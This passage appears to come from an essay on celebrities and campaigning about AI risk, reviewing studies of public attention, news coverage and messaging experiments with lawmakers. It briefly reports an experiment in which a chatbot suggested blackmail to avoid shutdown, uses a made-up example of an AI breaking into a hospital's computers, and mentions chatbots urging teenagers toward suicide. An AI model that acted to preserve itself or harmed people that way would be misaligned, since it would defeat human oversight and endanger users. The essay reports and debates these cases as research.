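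This argument is strongest on questions of values. Everyone is entitled to judge how much risk to accept and for what benefit. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, for example, doesn't need training in computer science to say that he doesn't want AI to imitate humans. The likelihood that an AI system will escape human control is a matter for evidence, and most actors have nothing to add to it. The 2025 statement separates the two questions by setting one condition for scientists and another for the public.

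A celebrity has the same claim to be heard as a call-centre worker. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* therefore recommends going to town halls, unions and churches. Celebrities help this approach only by passing on what less famous people think. Researchers could check whether celebrities do so by comparing their demands with surveys of the people they claim to represent.

### Fame, expertise and motive

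A famous person can make a disputed claim sound settled. In Hardin's announcement, the actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. The statement he signed defines superintelligence only as AI that greatly outperforms people at mental tasks. Fry's admirers wouldn't learn from him that experts disagree about whether people could control such a system.

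In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2026) makes a similar complaint about a documentary. She objects that the film puts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, alongside Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt describes as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. That description is unfair to someone who helped found the field of AI safety. More broadly, she argues that viewers can't easily tell how much authority each speaker deserves.

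Supporters can answer that a celebrity doesn't have to pose as an expert. Hank Green, for instance, interviews people on several sides and is open about his own doubts. This answer works if audiences listen to the guests, but some may remember only that a host they like seemed worried.

AI company leaders have expertise that celebrities lack, but they also have a financial interest. In September 2026, when several of them called for a pause, the digital rights group Fight for the Future responded with *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*. Its director, Evan Greer, argued that the public can't trust self-interested billionaires but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. Greer wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts, civil society groups and the communities most affected, and to avoid rules that entrench the largest companies.

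The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* links the warnings to fundraising. Seventeen days after Dario Amodei published an essay on existential risks, Anthropic raised $30 billion. The timing proves little, because investors had probably been negotiating before the essay appeared. Elon Musk is a clearer case of mixed motives. O'Brien notes that Musk signed the 2023 pause letter while quietly founding a company to compete with those he wanted to pause.

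The sales-pitch charge would gain support if investors put more money into companies after such warnings, or if the rules executives propose would mainly burden smaller rivals. Neither finding would show that the warnings are false.

### Simplified messages

Dramatic content does better in popular formats. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper. It then got 10 million views.

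Weiss-Blatt accuses *The AI Doc* of misleading viewers about the same research. Jeffrey Ladish says in the film that the model learned to blackmail on its own. She replies that the researchers tried hundreds of prompts and pressured the model heavily to get that result. She also disputes the campaigner Connor Leahy's line, which Tegmark and Sanders have repeated elsewhere, that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws already cover AI, though none requires a company to show that a new model is safe before building it.

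Ladish and Leahy both work on AI risk, so fame isn't the cause of these errors. Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, oversimplified too. His institute's poll found that 5% of Americans supported the current state of unregulated development, and he announced that 95% didn't want a race to superintelligence. That counts everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, including anyone undecided. In the same poll, 64% favored holding off until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe.

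A cautious message can also mislead. Soares believes this happened with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies. He thinks politicians mistook it for ordinary regulation of a young industry because its supporters didn't focus on extinction. A friend of his who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have avoided the governor's veto. Soares admits the evidence fits both readings.

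Leicht worries that a movement can get stuck with a simple demand. Experts can revise a proposal when the technology changes, but a movement's supporters may see the revision as betrayal. If people had rallied around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, they would now be asking for something unworkable.

Researchers would have to ask viewers what they believe before and after watching to find out whether simplification does harm. Someone who leaves *The AI Doc* with a false idea about sandwiches may still have learned something about what AI companies are trying to build.

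### Unpopular messengers

Ruthenis and Leicht both worry about first impressions. If, as Ruthenis believes, a failed attempt at persuasion makes the next one harder, people who first hear about AI risk from someone they find ridiculous may never be persuaded. Leicht says the public knows so little about AI safety that the field's most visible supporters will determine how people see it. He thinks the field has already suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was one of effective altruism's biggest donors.

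The Center for AI Safety faced this problem with one of its own staff. According to Transformer, the center hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. A campaign would find it harder to part ways with a film star, who is not its employee and can keep talking about AI.

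When Ruthenis warned that small protests could give people a bad first impression, a commenter objected that there was no evidence for this. Ruthenis asked for evidence that such protests help, and neither produced a study. Leicht concedes that, according to research on other movements, radical activists can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly separate. He doubts that AI safety groups could keep that separation, because the same donors may fund both. Researchers could test his prediction by checking whether people who dislike a celebrity campaigner also lose trust in independent scientists who give a similar warning.

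### Speeding up the race

*Catching the Eye of Sauron*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to courting powerful people on the grounds that the last time someone "engaged" Elon Musk, the result was OpenAI. As with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a warning about AI reached someone with the money and ambition to build it.

By December 2026 this is a weak reason to keep film stars quiet, because investors and governments already know that AI could be powerful, and leading companies openly say they want to build superintelligence. The remaining danger is that officials will hear a warning about an all-powerful technology and decide that their country must have it first. Tegmark hopes for the reverse, and told O'Brien that campaigners should stigmatise the race until the US government steps in. The test is whether officials who take the extinction warning seriously then favour restraint or more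 speed.

### Who loses attention

Critics who focus on AI's present harms fear that attention to celebrities and the risk of extinction will distract from those harms. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, already skews many debates about how AI affects society. UnHerd contrasts what it calls science-fiction scenarios with documented problems, such as dangerous medical advice and chatbots that persuaded teenagers to kill themselves.

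Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in April that money on both sides had polarised the field. She said policymakers saw AI safety as something to embrace or push back against, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. The sums have grown since then. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a safety group with ties to three political committees, one for each party and one bipartisan. The $80 million it claims is still well below the total that Leading the Future claimed in the spring.

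Transformer lists people who are largely missing from the AI safety field, including graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by fake sexual images and content moderators in Nairobi. Alex McCoy, of Humans First, wants a movement to put such people at its centre because they will fight hardest. An actor who takes the only witness seat at a hearing could displace one of them.

Attention isn't always a fixed quantity, though. A famous person might bring in viewers who would otherwise have watched nothing about AI. Celebrities also aren't tied to one cause. Two days before its statement about company leaders, Fight for the Future published a demand from prominent online creators that two American hardware chains stop mass surveillance.

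Crowding out is easiest to detect where space is limited, such as on the witness list at a congressional hearing or a newspaper's front page. Researchers could count how often workers and civil rights groups appear there, and see whether the number falls as extinction gets more coverage.

### The charge of manufactured concern

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) explains in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks was relying on research by Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk to a small circle of donors and described the result as a top-down movement. As evidence that "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

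Open Philanthropy, which Weiss-Blatt called by far the largest donor, replied that it supported nonpartisan work on the risks of AI so that people could enjoy its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that hundreds of groups using similar language didn't amount to coordination. He also said that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't the dangers the billionaires talk about.

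Adelstein's second point is the stronger one. China and the United States differ in so many ways that one poll can't show what caused the gap. If the donors' money had created American distrust, one would expect Americans to fear existential risk most, since that is what the donors paid to publicise. Yet it came last in the Seismic Foundation's ranking of public concerns. It is much less clear that the money created the public's unease than that it built organisations.

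The other side pays for messengers too. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *Wired* report that marketing agencies working for a group called Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI as a threat. This makes Sacks's complaint look one-sided, but doesn't refute it. Safety campaigners have also made his complaint easier to believe. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First Action for demanding transparency from AI companies while passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors.

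Leicht thinks the charge can do damage even where it is false. A politician doesn't much care about the votes of 5,000 activists, but may take them as a sign that many other voters feel the same way. If the politician learns that a funded campaign recruited the activists, that sign loses its value, and the politician may start to dismiss people who called on their own initiative. Supporters of a popular movement reply that votes count no matter who inspired them. Who is right depends on whether lawmakers discount voters' messages after learning that a campaign prompted them.

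Leicht would rather see small groups that speak for a real constituency on a narrow issue, such as artists on copyright. Those groups could include some famous people. A singer who objects to AI companies copying her songs knows the subject firsthand, and Sacks would struggle to argue that a billionaire had prompted her objection.

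## Measuring attention: polls, searches and lawmakers' messages

Much of the case for recruiting famous people depends on lawmakers taking up a subject after the public does. Researchers have tested this by counting how often each group mentions an issue and checking which group tends to take it up first. Others have measured what the news covers, what people search for and which problems they rank highest.

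### How to test who leads

Lawmakers and the public may talk about AI in the same weeks without either influencing the other. To work out the order, researchers often use a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each group's attention from the recent attention of all the groups. With two groups and a memory of one week, the equation for lawmakers is:

Lₜ = a + bLₜ₋₁ + cPₜ₋₁ + eₜ

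Lₜ is the number of posts about AI that lawmakers write this week. Lₜ₋₁ and Pₜ₋₁ are the numbers that lawmakers and the public wrote last week. The coefficient b measures how much of the lawmakers' attention carries over from one week to the next, and c measures how much last week's public posts add to the prediction. The constant a is the number of posts that lawmakers would write anyway, and eₜ is the part of this week's total that the equation does not predict. A matching equation predicts the public's posts from Lₜ₋₁ and Pₜ₋₁.

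Researchers estimate the values that best fit the past record. If c is clearly above zero, and lawmakers' posts barely predict the public's, researchers conclude that the public leads lawmakers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 2, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, with public posts counted in thousands. In a normal week the public writes 40,000 posts and lawmakers write 10. The equation gives 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 10, so nothing changes. Then public posts jump to 60,000 for one week:

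| Week | Public posts (thousands) | Lawmakers' posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 12 |
| 4 | 40 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 40 | 10.3 |

In week 3 the equation gives 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 12. In week 4 the public's jump is no longer in the equation, but some of the lawmakers' extra attention carries over, which gives 2 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.1 × 40 = 10.8. The extra posts add up to 2 + 0.8 + 0.32 and so on, or about 3.3. Researchers call this total a cumulative impulse response.

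Now suppose that lawmakers never look at what the public posts. In week 2 an AI system breaks into a hospital's computers, and the public writes 20,000 extra posts that week. Lawmakers wait for a staff briefing and write two extra posts in week 3, and 40% of that extra attention carries over each week, as before. The table would be the same, and a researcher would again estimate c at 0.1. But if a campaign paid for 20,000 extra posts in a quiet week, lawmakers would write about three extra posts in the first case and none in the second.

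Adding the break-in to the equation solves the problem only if the public sometimes posts more when there has been no break-in. Otherwise break-ins and increases in posting always happen together, and nobody can separate their effects.

### Congress and the public on AI, 2017 to 2019

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, applied these methods to AI. To represent the public, Schiff collected 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff also found accounts for 639 of the 645 people who served in Congress in that period, but only 291 of them mentioned AI, in a total of 1,477 posts. To represent the media, Schiff used 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned AI.

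Schiff then used keywords to sort the messages into three frames, which could overlap. The innovation frame covered economic growth, industry and research. The ethics frame covered matters such as bias, rights, transparency and safety. The competition frame covered rivalry with China. None dealt specifically with extinction.

One set of tests compared the groups within the same week. When public posts rose by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary swing, posts by Congress changed as follows:

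| Subject of the posts | Extra posts by Congress | Change from weekly average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the chance of finding a relationship at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, the public had influence on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition.

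In the other direction, a similar rise in posts by Congress went with only a 2.4% rise in public posts. Much of this contrast arises because the public wrote about 31,000 posts a week and Congress about seven, and small counts swing more in percentage terms. The two relationships also had almost the same p-value, so the contrast is weaker evidence of one-way influence than it looks.

Schiff's vector autoregression is better evidence about which group's attention came first, because it used attention from the previous two weeks and included all three groups at once. Public posts again predicted later posts by Congress, accounting for 9% to 10% of the variation in them, but posts by Congress did not predict later public posts. As before, the public led on AI overall and on the innovation frame, but not on the other two frames.

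Schiff warns against treating these results as proof of causation, because the models left out elections and focusing events. Schiff also argues that an outside event is a less likely explanation when influence appears to run mostly one way. That argument is only partly reassuring because, as in the invented hospital break-in, an event can produce a one-way pattern whenever one group reacts more slowly than the other. Members of Congress may well react more slowly than people on Twitter, since they have staff and party leaders to consult.

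The finding about frames is also uncertain. The p-values imply margins of error of about 16 percentage points for innovation and 18 for ethics, so the gap between 20% and 13% could easily be due to chance. Congress wrote only about two posts a week on each subject, too few to rule out a moderate public influence on its posts about ethics.

Even so, the public probably wasn't the main reason Congress became interested in AI ethics. In three years, ethics rose from almost none of Congress's AI posts to about half, but only from 5% or 6% of public posts to 8%. Academics, civil rights groups or journalists may have driven the change, though Schiff did not track the first two. Lawmakers can apparently take up an ethical concern without widespread public concern, which gives some support to the quiet approach that AI safety groups once preferred.

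Schiff expects that people who used the #AI hashtag were younger, better educated, more urban and more often male than Americans in general, and suggests that these traits partly explain their enthusiasm for innovation. *New York Times* coverage had no measurable relationship with how much they posted in the same week. That doesn't fit McCombs and Shaw's agenda-setting theory, but people who follow AI closely may think it matters without reading about it in a general newspaper.

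### Whose attention Congress follows

In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) studied which members of the public the 113th Congress (2013–2014) responded to. They used a computer model to sort its members' 651,116 Twitter posts by topic and picked out 46 political issues, none of which was AI. They then compared the posts with those of 25,000 randomly chosen US users, 10,000 people who followed major news outlets, and 10,000 supporters of each party. They counted people as supporters if they followed at least three of a party's members of Congress and none of the other's. They also tracked 36 large news outlets to check whether the media were leading both lawmakers and the public.

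They measured attention as the share of a group's posts about an issue, and their vector autoregression used data from the previous seven days. If a party's supporters raised their attention to an issue by 10 percentage points for one day, the model predicted a total rise of about 3 points among that party's lawmakers over the next 15 days. For a similar rise among the randomly chosen users, it predicted a rise of 2 points among Democrats in Congress and 1.5 among Republicans.

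Lawmakers also led the public, but less strongly. When Republican lawmakers raised their attention by 10 points, the model predicted that Republican supporters' attention would rise by only 1.25 points. But lawmakers talked about politics far more than the public did, so large shifts were more likely to start with lawmakers.

Barberá and colleagues conclude that lawmakers rarely follow the general public. The gap between 3 points and 2 is too small to explain this by itself. The other reason is that ordinary users paid so little attention to politics that a 10-point jump was unlikely. A film star whose fans seldom follow politics would have to interest a great many of them before lawmakers noticed. A commentator with a smaller audience of committed Republicans might do more to influence Republican lawmakers, though neither study tested individual speakers.

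Lawmakers' responsiveness to their supporters also varied by issue. Democrats in Congress followed their supporters most on health care reform and also responded strongly on gun violence, while Republicans followed theirs most on a scandal at the tax agency and on problems with the new health care law. Lawmakers tended to respond more when an issue already mattered a lot to their supporters. This suggests that a speaker could influence lawmakers indirectly by making AI a regular subject among one party's supporters, even if no single appeal led to a response.

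Schiff found that the public led on AI. This doesn't necessarily conflict with these results, because people who posted about AI in 2017 had sought out the subject and so resembled the attentive users in the earlier study more than the random ones. Schiff couldn't tell which party the people who posted supported.

The studies differ more over the media. In 2013 and 2014, shifts in news coverage predicted later shifts in every other group more strongly than the reverse. But Schiff's vector autoregression showed only a weak and uncertain lead for the *New York Times*. One newspaper may be a poor substitute for 36 outlets, especially on a technical subject that it covered only a few times a day.

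Both studies measured what lawmakers posted, and posting takes very little effort. A member of Congress can mention AI whenever it is in the news without ever supporting a bill on it.

### Which dangers reach the news

If news coverage does influence politicians, it matters which of AI's dangers journalists write about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported some harm or risk from AI. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, and one article could mention several kinds of risk:

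| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs, deception and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

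A celebrity who warned of extinction would therefore have been adding to a fairly small part of the coverage, and one who talked about jobs to a larger part. The low figure for existential risk also makes it harder to argue that such warnings had pushed other harms out of the news, at least until late 2024. The figure doesn't settle the question, because the count gives a front-page story and a brief item equal weight.

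Existential risk took up the largest share of coverage in Europe and the Middle East and the smallest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental harm more often, in 2.4% of articles compared with 0.7% for right-leaning ones. Campaigners may be wrong to assume that conservative audiences have heard less about extinction.

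The percentages are approximate because an AI model, GPT-4o, sorted the articles, and its answers often differed from those of human coders. It scored 0.60 on a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. Allaham and colleagues reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that the human coders had found.

In a separate study of six countries, Allaham and colleagues used broader categories, and the model's score was 0.90. They found that social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles about AI's harms, 37.3% of American ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. American outlets gave the least space to malicious uses such as cyberattacks and disinformation (31.1%), and Australian outlets gave the most (38.6%).

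In the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets often meant different things by the same risk. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets' examples included chatbots that favoured left-wing views and Google's Gemini producing pictures of the American founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. A public figure who called for "fair AI" could win approval from both audiences without bringing them closer to agreeing on a law.

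The two content studies probably share many articles, since the same researchers used the same news database for the same period. Both also left out paywalled articles. In the six-country study, the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they identified, so the results describe free online news better than the newspapers that many officials read.

### Where AI ranks among other problems

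People may not treat a subject as a priority even when the news covers it heavily. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than unemployment, war, mental health and climate change. Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and 60% about its effect on relationships.

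The wording of the question explains part of the contrast. A worker who fears that software will replace her may choose unemployment as the bigger problem, and the pollster then records nothing about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues think the public sees AI less as a separate problem than as one of several forces making life less secure. Several of them work for campaign groups, and their paper, which also tests different messages, argues for talking about jobs and children instead of extinction. But campaigners would have little reason to invent a low rank for AI.

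More recent American surveys had similar results. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) reports that economic problems dominated a Pew survey of 5,103 adults in April 2026. In late October, just before the midterm elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. In another national survey, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

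Worry about AI grew during the same period. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's effect on the environment also rose over the year.

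Concern about AI can rise while its rank stays low, because the rank also depends on concern about the other issues on the list. In the Pew survey, the shares of people who called health care costs and the budget deficit very big problems had also grown over the year. A campaign could judge its famous backers by whether AI had become a bigger concern among a particular party's supporters, or in the district of a lawmaker who would soon vote on it. That would be more reasonable than asking whether AI had passed inflation in the polls, a test that all of them would probably fail.

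### Dating a change in opinion

Most polls are taken too far apart to show what caused a change in opinion. In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) instead asked 11 American adults a day, starting in April 2024, how far they agreed with further development of AI. By the end of May 2026, Jones had collected 8,551 answers. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30.

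Support rose slowly and then began to fall around 18 April 2025, a date Jones estimates to within a few weeks. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, whose signers included celebrities, appeared in October 2025, so it cannot have started the decline, though it may have contributed later. The 2023 open letters are also unlikely causes, since support was still rising a year after they appeared.

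Each week's survey answers came from 77 people, too few to detect a small effect from a single speech or video. The respondents belonged to a paid online panel and were not a representative sample. The question measured what people thought of AI development, not how much they cared about it, so someone could move from mild support to mild opposition without thinking of AI as a political issue.

### Searches after the 2023 warnings

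Search data measure attention more directly, because people search when they want to know more. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at American and international events that should have made people curious about the dangers of AI. These included the 2023 letter calling for a pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed it, and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout.

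Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose death led to a lawsuit. His death seems to have led more people to look up what governments could do than hundreds of expert signatures had. The theory of focusing events would predict this, although a single rise in searches can't show how much was due to the death itself and how much to the volume of coverage.

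The low figures for 2023 may underestimate the letters' effect. Someone who heard about the pause letter could have searched for "ChatGPT", "AI letter" or the name of a signer, and someone who had read a full news report might not have searched at all. Services such as Google Trends also usually show searches relative to the busiest point on a chart, not as a number of people, so a line near zero can still represent many searches if another term has a large spike.

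Jones notes that searches for "artificial intelligence" doubled in the five years to 2025. Many of the people searching probably wanted to use AI. Search totals don't distinguish a student looking for homework help from a voter worried about losing control of machines, so campaigners should be wary of treating the growth as interest in their cause.

### Opposition to data centres

Data centres are a more familiar kind of political issue, because people can see and hear them and object to their planning applications. EconoTimes reports a poll from autumn 2026 in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. The 46 local measures that voters passed that November suggest that this opposition also affected how people voted.

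Neither figure shows how much opponents cared about data centres compared with other issues. Saying no to a hypothetical building takes no effort, and people who came out to vote for Congress could approve a local restriction on the same ballot. Better measures would be how many people attended planning meetings, gave money or switched their vote because of a data centre.

News coverage from before late 2024 is little help in understanding why people object, because fewer than one in fifty articles about AI's harms mentioned the environment. An issue can apparently go from receiving little coverage to being the subject of local votes within two years.

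### Whether the older findings still hold

The two studies of Congress ended before ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience in November 2022. When Schiff's data begin, few lawmakers said anything about AI, and a little public interest may have been enough to change that. By late 2026 they were hearing from companies, unions, super PACs, foreign governments and neighbours of data centres. A rise in public posts could now make less difference because lawmakers face so much other pressure, or more because they know that voters have opinions on the subject.

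The frames have also changed. Rivalry with China appeared in almost none of Congress's AI posts in 2017 but in about a quarter of them in 2019. Schiff notes that a safety frame, which includes existential risk, became more prominent in the 2020s. Lawmakers' responses to posts about economic growth don't show how they would respond to public alarm about extinction.

Repeating the studies would be difficult. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ended the free access to data that many researchers had relied on. AI systems can also write convincing posts in large numbers now, so post counts are a less reliable measure of how many people care. Researchers could use calls to congressional offices, attendance at town halls or daily surveys instead.

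None of these would solve the problem of outside events. Campaign groups that pay creators are better placed to solve it, because they control when the videos appear. If a group chose at random which weeks to pay for, and lawmakers consistently said more about AI after those weeks than after the others, outside events such as an accident or a news story would be unlikely to explain the difference.

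## Experiments with lawmakers and the public

When researchers randomly assign people to receive different messages, outside events such as an AI accident affect every group alike. Researchers studying AI have used such experiments mostly to test messages rather than messengers. Several well-known results come from studies that changed both at once or had no comparison group.

### Stories and facts for state legislators

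In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what gets lawmakers to look at AI policy. Working with an AI think tank, they sent one of six emails, chosen at random, to each of more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Two versions told a story, two offered expert information, and two gave only the think tank's background. One of each pair emphasised technological competition and the other emphasised ethics. Their later account, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), gives the example of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

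They counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar that December. Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the background emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the background emails, about 13 would have responded to either of the other two kinds. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition, and this held for both parties.

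The background emails linked only to the think tank's website, so some of the increase may just show that legislators would rather read about AI than about a think tank. The comparison between stories and facts is fairer, but the difference is too small to favour either. A click also doesn't show agreement, and a member of staff may have made it. Outside AI, *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

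Every email came from the same think tank, so the experiment compared messages, not senders. The emails got their response without a famous name, and nobody knows whether one would have improved it. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* comes a little closer to testing the effect of the sender. It describes five randomised trials on addiction policy, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to legislators. In the first two, legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. A personal story changes both what the email says and what the reader knows about the sender, so these trials can't separate the two effects. They give some support to the idea that a musician whose voice AI has copied would get more attention from lawmakers than a musician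 with general worries about AI.

Legislators were more likely to engage with the emails if their state had no AI laws, or if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions. This is a problem for campaigners, because the legislators with the least access to information are often in the legislatures that respond least.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, found broad bipartisan support for AI policy in its early period and attributed this partly to the lack of established party cues. There were more such cues by 2026, so legislators might react differently to the same six emails.

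### Local officials who feel unprepared

People who make decisions about a subject they don't understand may be unusually open to outside advice. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. About half (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. But 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years, so many may have felt no urgent need to learn about AI.

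Their opinions still changed a lot in a year. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

This survey didn't vary the messenger or the message. ChatGPT and the letter calling for a pause both came out between the two waves, and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared at about the time of the second. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT is a likely cause of the change but accept they can't rule out others. The survey also doesn't show whom these officials would listen to. An official who feels uninformed presumably wants someone who can answer follow-up questions, which most actors can't do.

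### A scientist or a journalist

The cleanest test of a messenger's effect comes from *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), which randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to five groups. One group read nothing. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by more with the right policies. The other two read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. Within each pair, one text attributed the information to scientists and the other to a news article, with nearly identical wording otherwise. Because the experiment varied the messenger and the message independently, their effects can be separated.

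Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The texts changed the rating by this many points:

| Text | Attributed to scientists | Attributed to news |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text mattered a great deal, but the messenger had hardly any effect. The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one of more than a dozen outcomes, whether people preferred a fridge with AI in it. With that many tests, one such result is about what chance would produce. Brodeur and colleagues point out that Hafner and colleagues also found that the content mattered and the messenger did not, in an earlier experiment on home heating with four types of messenger.

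The experiment could have missed small effects. The fridge result was a difference of 9 points with a p-value of 0.036, which implies a margin of error of about 8 points, so a messenger effect of 4 or 5 points on that scale would probably have gone undetected. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and each earned 75 cents.

A larger problem with applying the result to celebrities is that the messengers differed so little. Participants read a few words about a source, without seeing a face or a name they knew. Both sources were also respectable. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked US adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, the trusted sources included both university researchers and independent technology journalists, though one in five adults trusted nobody. A scientist might do much better against someone people distrust,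 such as the head of an AI company.

The negative text dealt only with electricity and emissions, but people who read it became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. Campaigners may find this useful, since complaints about data centres may make listeners warier of AI in general.

### Quotations without names

In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, published a test of quotations from five prominent people. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed the quotations to almost 6,200 Americans in random order:

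| Speaker | Main point | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must develop moral judgement | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI harms working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time | The US should cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

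Toscano and Stone removed the speakers' names, so respondents judged only the words. Pope Leo's sentence did best in this table, but that result doesn't measure the effect of papal authority. His sentence was also the hardest to disagree with, because he calls for good character without mentioning any law, company or cost. Andreessen's praise of AI drew almost as much disagreement (31%) as agreement.

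The same survey included a randomised experiment on candidates. Each respondent read about a Democrat or a Republican who held one of three positions on AI, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Candidates of both parties did better when they wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children. A Republican candidate in a strongly Republican state lost support by backing a federal law to limit state regulation of AI, while Republican voters in Democratic states liked the same position.

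This experiment randomised the politician's party, but it measured how a position on AI affects voters' support for the politician. A campaign recruiting senators would want to know whether a senator's backing increases support for the position, which the experiment did not measure. Toscano and Stone advise caution about people's reports of how they would vote. Their institute had publicly opposed federal limits on state AI laws.

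### Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face incident

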